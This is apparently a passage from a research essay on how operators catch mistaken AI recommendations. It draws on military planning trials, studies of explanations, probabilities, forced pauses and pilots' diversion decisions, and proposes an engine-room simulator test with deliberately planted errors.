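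The comparison somewhat favours the tool. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, told Breaking Defense that the problems were deliberately outside the crews' normal training (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). The company behind the best tool had also reorganised all the briefing data so that its software could read it. The simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused errors earlier, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand.

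The 48% figure also raises doubts about crews as a safeguard, because people who made unworkable plans about half the time might have trouble recognising one from a machine. Checking a plan can be easier than making one, but only if the checker knows what to look for. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, Major General Luke Cropsey argued for first limiting AI tools to narrow uses where operators have a good idea of what the results should look like. The DASH 3 problems were much less familiar than those uses.

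It is also unclear who judged the plans. DefenseScoop reports that the squadron hosting the experiments analyses their results, and the Department of War says the 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force research unit, collected data on the operators. Neither says who decided which plans were workable, or whether those people knew which plans came from a machine. Knowing this could bias their judgement in either direction.

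A follow-up in May 2026 linked three kinds of tool. One identified objects, another matched them with weapons or other resources, and a third wrote plans. If each step were right 90% of the time and errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time. A plan could also follow logically from a wrong identification. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund told DefenseScoop that data analysis was continuing, but early trends showed much faster decisions. Henley writes in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that software measured the decision process in real time, but gives no error figures.

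Claude told reporters that, for the foreseeable future, people would have to check that the machines' plans were workable. The published accounts don't cover how often the crews caught an unworkable plan.

### Why ratings and predictions can mislead

Asking crews whether they like or trust an assistant is much easier than measuring whether they catch its mistakes. Another shortcut is to test whether people can predict what the AI will recommend, on the theory that those who understand a tool will use it well. Researchers call this prediction a proxy task because it stands in for the decision they care about.

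In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested two shortcuts for evaluating AI explanations, having people predict the AI's answer and asking which explanations they trust and prefer. They ran two online experiments about the fat content of meals, with explanations that used either examples or rules. People predicted the AI's answer in one experiment and made the decision themselves with the AI's help in the other. Results on the prediction task did not match results on the decision task. Even in the decision task, the explanations people trusted and preferred did not reliably predict how well they decided.

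An engineer on the ferry could easily learn that the tool recommends half load whenever the temperature rises slowly. She would then score perfectly on a prediction task but might still follow the tool when the pump is failing. She might also rate its explanations highly because they are short and clear. Judging meals is very different from running an engine room, so the experiments don't show how large the gap would be for a trained crew. But Kayser and colleagues found a similar mismatch among doctors and medical students, who liked written explanations best even though these made wrong advice harder to reject.

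### What Europe's aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gave developers detailed guidance in a 2024 concept paper on machine-learning applications. EASA asks for explanations that are understandable, reliable and relevant, given at a suitable time and level of detail. In November 2025 the agency built on this work in NPA 2025-07, its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

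These requirements are sensible, since a late or confusing explanation would certainly make errors harder to catch. But they cover only the explanation, and detection also depends on what the crew does with it. The concept paper sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that crews must catch. A developer could produce clear, timely explanations that pilots understand perfectly but that still lead them to accept bad advice. A test would have to include such advice to show whether crews can detect it.

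### A test with planted errors

A test of whether crews can detect misleading explanations could use an engine-room simulator and pairs of engineers who normally work together. In each scenario, the tool recommends half load. The experimenters vary the coolant pressure, which determines whether that advice is right, and the reason the tool gives for it, which the manual may or may not support.

| | Normal pressure: half load is right | Low pressure: the engine must stop |
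|---|---|---|
| Supported reason | The tool cites the sentence in section 7.4 that calls for half load after a slow rise | Same words and citation |
| Unsupported reason | The tool claims that a slow rise always means a fouled cooler, and cites a page on fuel filters | Same words and citation |

The advice in each row is identical, so crews cannot judge from its style whether it is right. They can tell only by looking at the engine or finding the second sentence of section 7.4. Comparing the rows shows whether a poor source makes crews more cautious, and whether it also makes them reject good advice. A third version that gives no reason would show what the explanation adds. Some crews should also work without the tool, a comparison that the MIT experiment lacked.

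Different crews would get different versions of a scenario, and each crew would see only one, because a crew that saw several would learn to look at the pressure gauge. Other scenarios would involve fuel, steering or electrical faults. Perhaps nine in ten recommendations should be right, because a tool that fails half the time keeps people unusually alert. Before the test, engineers who don't know what the tool will recommend should work out the right action in each scenario, to catch mistakes in the answer key.

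The emergency should set the time limit. In the low-pressure version, the simulated engine could seize after 90 seconds unless someone shuts it down. The crew would also have to answer calls from the bridge and deal with other alarms. The engineers would keep their usual roles and talk freely, so the test would cover whether they notice the error, speak up and persuade a colleague.

The experimenters would then report agreement, detection and recovery rates for each version, along with the time to detection, which runs from when the advice appears until someone objects to it or acts against it. Rejections and corrections would count only if they came before the deadline.

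Average time to detection is easy to misread because it leaves out errors that crews never notice. Suppose crews catch 8 of 20 errors with one explanation, after 15 seconds on average, and 15 of 20 with another, after 30 seconds. The first looks faster only because its average excludes the 12 errors that crews missed. A better method is to plot the share of errors caught within 10 seconds, 20 seconds and so on up to the deadline.

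Recordings would show who noticed the error and whether the other engineer listened. The experimenters should not rely on what crews remember checking, because pilots in earlier research remembered signs of an engine fire when none had appeared.

### How uncertain a detection rate is

Suppose the crews see 20 wrong recommendations and catch 14, a detection rate of 70%. Another 20 could easily give a different rate. The table shows the range of true rates that fit each result reasonably well, calculated as a 95% Wilson interval.

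| Wrong recommendations shown | Caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| 20 | 14 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 20 | 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 200 | 140 | 70% | 63% to 76% |

With 14 of 20 errors caught, the true miss rate might be anywhere from about one in seven to about half. Even a perfect score is limited reassurance, because crews that miss one error in seven would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time.

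These intervals assume that each result is independent. But if four crews see five wrong recommendations each, a careful crew may catch all five and a careless one none, so results from the same crew may be correlated. A standard correction divides the number of recommendations by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number per crew and r is the correlation between results from the same crew. With five per crew and a correlation of 0.2, the 20 recommendations provide about as much information as 11 independent ones. The interval around 70% then widens to 41% to 89%.

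Comparing two explanations takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of recognising a real difference between detection rates of 50% and 70%, the experimenters would need about 93 wrong recommendations for each explanation. If two of the 20 recommendations in a session are wrong, that means about 47 sessions per explanation, before any correction for correlated results. Making more recommendations wrong would reduce the number of sessions, but would also make the tool less like one a crew would use.

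### Why announcing the errors distorts the result

Warning crews that some recommendations will be deliberately wrong can change the detection rate without making crews any better at telling good advice from bad. In this invented example, the warning changes the crews' threshold for accepting advice but not their sensitivity.

| | No warning | Warning about planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 90% | 70% |
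| Wrong recommendations caught | 39% | 68% |
| Sensitivity d' | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The warned crews catch more errors, but they also reject three times as many correct recommendations. A warning can also make crews check the instruments more carefully, which would raise sensitivity, but they may not keep this up through months of routine work with a tool that is nearly always right. Telling crews the number of errors is worse, because a crew that has found them all can stop checking.

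Experimenters should tell crews that the tool is usually right but can make mistakes, as an operator would in service. Crews would agree beforehand to a simulator study that withholds some details, and the experimenters would explain the planted errors afterwards.

Crews may still become suspicious once they catch an error. The experimenters should therefore report results for the first wrong recommendation in each session separately, since it comes closest to the surprise of a real failure. These results are hard to collect because each crew can supply only one, so 20 results require 20 crews.

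## Ways of matching trust to reliability

If crews in such a test miss too many wrong recommendations, designers can try to match their trust to the tool's reliability by changing what the tool shows or how people use it. Citations and a second crew member can help under some conditions. Designers can also make the explanation easier to check, replace it with a probability, slow people down, or provide information without a recommendation.

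### Explanations and probabilities compared

Cohen and colleagues compared written explanations with probabilities in three experiments. The participants, students of science and technical subjects, earned money for each right answer.

In the first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles, each a grid of nine panels with one missing. They picked the missing panel, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation for it in words or as a heat map. They could change their answer after each step. The explanation made people more confident but not more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, changed little after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. People had already settled on an answer before they saw the explanation, which may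 have limited its influence.

In the second experiment, 100 people in five groups of 20 solved ten hard puzzles, and the AI was right on six. In the third, 80 people in four groups of 20 answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and the AI was again right on six.

| Task and support | Agreement rate | Recovery rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
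| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions, AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions, AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions, experts' explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people with explanations accepted more right answers but recovered from fewer wrong ones. On the logic questions, the AI's explanations did best on both measures.

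The percentages make the evidence from the puzzles look stronger than it is. The recovery rates of 16.2% and 37.5% are 13 and 30 decisions, each out of 80, and the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = .055). The two groups also used different AI models. One got answers and explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other got answers and probabilities from DCNet, a neural network trained on such puzzles. The researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group so that each model would get six out of ten right. One group's wrong answers may simply have been easier to spot.

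The paper's first version, *The Persuasion Paradox*, stated that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from errors on the visual puzzles. The revised version makes softer claims. The first version also called ratings of trust and clarity poor predictors of performance, which does not fit the second and third experiments. In those experiments, the kind of support that people trusted most also gave them the highest accuracy. This was probabilities for the puzzles and the AI's explanations for the logic questions.

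### How the choice depends on accuracy and harm

Even if the difference on the puzzles is real, it does not follow that probabilities are always better. A person's accuracy depends on how often the AI is right, written here as p:

accuracy = p × agreement + (1 − p) × recovery

When the tool is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6), explanations give an accuracy of 0.6 × 84.2% + 0.4 × 16.2% = 57.0%, and probabilities give 60.5%. As p rises, agreeing with the tool when it is right matters more, and recovering from its errors matters less. The two give equal accuracy near p = 0.72, and explanations give higher accuracy above that. At p = 0.9, explanations would lead by about 77% to 72%.

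This counts every mistake equally. Suppose instead that following wrong advice does k times as much harm as rejecting right advice. The expected harm per recommendation is then:

harm = p × (1 − agreement) + k × (1 − p) × (1 − recovery)

| Harm from following wrong advice, compared with rejecting right advice | Explanations are the better choice if the tool is right more than |
|---|---|
| Equal | 72% of the time |
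| 5 times as great | 93% of the time |
| 10 times as great | 96% of the time |
| 20 times as great | 98% of the time |

For example, suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations and is right 90% of the time. With explanations, people would reject about 14 right recommendations and fail to correct about 8 wrong ones. With probabilities, they would reject about 22 and fail to correct about 6. If each uncorrected error does ten times as much harm as a rejected right recommendation, the weighted totals are 98 for explanations and 84 for probabilities, so probabilities become the better choice.

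The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate tool, but they would probably become less careful. It also counts every failure to recover as following wrong advice, although some people rejected the AI's answer and picked another wrong one. With only 20 people in each group, the true crossing point could be well above or below 72%. The logic questions involve no such trade-off. The AI's explanations had both the highest agreement and the highest recovery there, so on those figures the explanations would be the best choice at any level of accuracy or harm.

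### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations help with some tasks and not others because people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain. In their theory, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task from scratch.

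They tested this on 731 people with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI chose the right exit 80% of the time. For some people, it also highlighted its route, and whenever the exit was wrong, the route ran through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, it made them do so less often. A route written out as "left, up, right" did no better than no explanation, probably because people had to trace it square by square.

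In another version, the route turned blue where it crossed the wall. Nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each solved maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

In a simplified form of the theory, a check is worthwhile if:

cost of checking < chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check reveals this × harm from following it

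In an emergency, checking a tool's advice is less worthwhile if the delay causes harm. Checking is also less worthwhile when the tool is very reliable, which may be one reason people grow careless with such tools.

The theory fits Cohen and colleagues' results fairly well. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, people had to match the words to the shapes, much like tracing a written route through a maze. Cohen and colleagues think explanations helped with the logic questions because both the questions and the explanations were in words. Another reason may be that the AI models were instructed to explain every answer option for the logic questions but only their chosen answer for the puzzles, which made it easier for people to compare the alternatives on the logic questions.

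Two results fit less well. The experts' explanations of the logic questions were also short and in words, but people recovered from fewer errors with them than with the AI's explanations. On the puzzles, people recovered from errors less often with written explanations than with any other kind of support. An explanation that is merely hard to check should leave people no worse off than having none, so these explanations probably also persuaded people.

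Checking was unusually effective in the mazes because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations are not this good. On the ferry, the tool's statements are all true, but they omit the low coolant pressure. A clearer version of the same explanation would take less time to check but would be no more likely to reveal the error. Displaying the coolant pressure beside the recommendation would make a quick check more likely to reveal it.

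### Saying how sure the tool is

A tool can express doubt in words, and the wording strongly affects how much people rely on its answers. In a test reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when it began "I'm fairly sure it's", and 92% when it began either "I'm quite sure it's" or "I'm completely sure it's".

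People interpret phrases that express uncertainty, such as "may be", inconsistently. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a research review, describes experiments in which the same phrase suggested a higher probability when the event was more common or its consequences were more severe. An engineer might therefore take "the pump may be failing" to mean a higher probability than "the filter may be dirty", even if the tool considers them equally likely. Language models also use such phrases differently from people, according to *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026).

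Cautious wording can make people rely on a tool less, but it helps them detect errors only if the tool is more cautious when it is wrong. Likewise, numerical probabilities help people detect errors only if they are lower when the tool is wrong. On the visual puzzles, DCNet often spread its probabilities over several options, and they followed its accuracy fairly closely. On the logic questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 usually gave its chosen answer a very high probability, whether or not it was right, and people were about as accurate with the probabilities as with the answer alone. Cohen and colleagues did not calibrate either set of probabilities, so the experiments cannot show how people would perform with calibrated ones.

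Probabilities can also be used to decide when a person needs to be involved. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the puzzles would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had stood whenever its first choice led its second by more than 10 percentage points, and the person's answer had stood otherwise. That is higher than either the people or the AI achieved. The calculation used answers that 20 people had already given, so it doesn't test how people would behave under such a rule. The rule would also take some decisions away from the crew. If a tool were as confident in its wrong answers as GPT-5 was on the logic questions, nobody would check those errors.

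### Forced pauses

Cognitive forcing interrupts a decision so that people think before they accept an answer, as checklists and diagnostic time-outs do in medicine. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forms of it on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Depending on the form, people had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, choose an answer before seeing it, or click a button to see it. Two other versions showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately.

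| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forced pause or extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient found when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient found overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped people avoid the AI's errors, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that accuracy fell when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67% based on these averages. One version without a pause, which showed the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was low, made no significant difference.

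People found the versions with forcing more complex, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that pauses that are too disruptive can increase mental load and reduce performance. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse, and also notes alert fatigue among physicians.

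In an emergency, crews may not have time to wait. In the trauma experiment, a 30-second pause would have used up all the time the surgeons and emergency physicians had after each report. Choosing an answer first is faster, but hurried people may choose badly or stick to their first idea. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop and colleagues found that time pressure slightly increased overreliance among people who answered first.

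### Questions before and after the advice

Some AI assistants now ask clarifying questions before they answer. These questions can make the advice fit the situation better, but they can also make people check it less. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues had 180 people make everyday decisions such as renting an apartment or buying earbuds. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then read three prepared answers, two of which broke a requirement listed on the screen.

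| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Sensitivity d' | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Criterion c | 0.00 | −0.38 |

Sensitivity and the criterion, calculated here from the acceptance rates, show a pattern like the ferry crew's in the worked example. The questions lowered people's threshold for accepting an answer but had little effect on their ability to tell good answers from bad. The figures are approximate because people sometimes asked for changes to a correct answer just because they preferred something else.

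People were most likely to miss errors close to the subject of a question the assistant had asked. In one scenario, the assistant asked whether the person wanted to install a smart lock without help. It then recommended a lock that suited that preference but would take two weeks to arrive, when the person needed it working within a week. People accepted 60% of answers with such errors, compared with 43% when the error was in a part of the decision the assistant had not asked about. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people felt the subject was settled, or that an answer matching their preference seemed well considered.

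People who answered the questions reported about as much trust in the assistant as the others did, but felt less need to double-check its answers. A questionnaire about trust would have missed this difference. On the ferry, the tool might ask when the crew last cleaned the cooler. An engineer who answers and then sees the date in the explanation may feel that the tool has properly accounted for the cooling system, although it still leaves out the coolant pressure.

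Another approach is to ask people questions meant to make them examine the advice. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which questions designed to prompt reasoning helped people recognise flawed claims. But in *Confirmation bias* (2025), questions written by an AI did not improve people's judgement of another AI's answers about law, surgery and an invented language. Experts thought only half of the high-priority questions were likely to help. A weak question can take up time a crew could spend looking at a gauge.

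### Information instead of recommendations

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested whether pilots make better decisions when a tool helps them throughout a flight than when it recommends an action once something goes wrong. Thirty-two professional pilots each flew a simulated Airbus A320 alone, and in three scenarios they had to choose another airport to land at.

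All the pilots had a table of nearby airports with runway, weather and fuel data, in one of four versions. The first was a plain table. The second recommended up to three airports after an emergency began. The third marked possible problems at each airport in yellow or red during normal flight and updated the marks in an emergency, but made no recommendation. The researchers call this continuous support. The fourth gave continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

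In the scenario designed to reveal overreliance, a power cut closed Hamburg airport and the tool recommended diverting to Hanover. This looked sensible, but the tool did not account for traffic, and many other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover.

| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
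| Continuous support and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Recommendations increased overreliance significantly compared with the plain table. The experiment was too small to show that continuous support was safer than recommendations, because a difference of two pilots could easily be due to chance. Continuous support also introduced a bias by marking slightly wet runways in red, which discouraged some pilots from choosing Berlin even though they considered the runways safe.

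What pilots did before looking at the recommendations may have mattered more. In the group that had only recommendations, just two pilots thought of traffic, and both had ignored the recommendations and drawn up their own options. Several pilots suggested that the tool should recommend nothing until they had made a decision. One compared this to a captain who avoids giving an opinion before the first officer: "Let the other one say it so that there is redundancy".

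Recommendations alone did not lead to faster decisions than continuous support. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided between 85 and 119 seconds sooner than those with the plain table. In the most urgent scenario, a passenger's heart attack over the sea, pilots with both kinds of help decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, although that difference might be due to chance (p = .073). Many of the pilots with both had already picked an airport during normal flight, and the recommendation confirmed their choice. Pilots who had only the recommendation had to check it first.

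Preparation helped less when events differed from what pilots had expected. They had mostly planned for an emergency that required a quick landing, so their plans were of little use when Hamburg closed and they had plenty of time.

### Training on known errors

Training takes no time during an emergency. If the ferry engineers know that their tool ignores coolant pressure, they can look at the pressure gauge whenever the tool recommends half load. Teaching them about this specific flaw shows them what to check, unlike a general warning that automation can be wrong.

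People may not remember a known limitation when it matters. Zhang and colleagues told their pilots that the tool considered only what was in the table, which did not include traffic. Six of the eight pilots who received only recommendations still chose Hanover without considering traffic. The warning was general, and practice with a case where traffic mattered might have worked better.

Evidence on other kinds of training is mixed. Lessons about automation bias helped the students Skitka and colleagues studied but not the professional crews Mosier and colleagues studied. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical research in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than education did. Training on a tool's particular errors also needs revising after the tool is updated, because the tool may make different mistakes and a crew that watches only for the old ones could miss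 them.

### What has been tested on experts under time pressure

Most of these remedies have little evidence from experts or from emergencies. Cohen and colleagues tested probabilities on students, and Buçinca and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues recruited their participants online. None of these experiments set an emergency deadline. Zhang and colleagues did test experts, but their pilots were under no time pressure when the tool recommended Hanover. In the urgent heart-attack scenario, nearly all the pilots chose the recommended airport, including those with the plain table, so that scenario could not show whether continuous support protects pilots from bad advice when they are in a hurry.

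Mosier and colleagues tested training and prompts to check the automation on professional crews, but neither worked. Stating the decision aid's confidence worked better in older simulator research on aircraft icing. Pilots' trust followed the aid's reliability more closely when it continually updated its stated confidence than when they knew only its overall reliability.

The icing research also compared two kinds of display, one that told pilots what to do and one that only described the icing. Both helped pilots on simulated approaches when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots performed worse than those with no aid, and the display that told them what to do caused more harm. A ferry tool that shows low coolant pressure and a slowly rising temperature may therefore be safer than one that recommends half load, provided the engineers know what those readings mean together.
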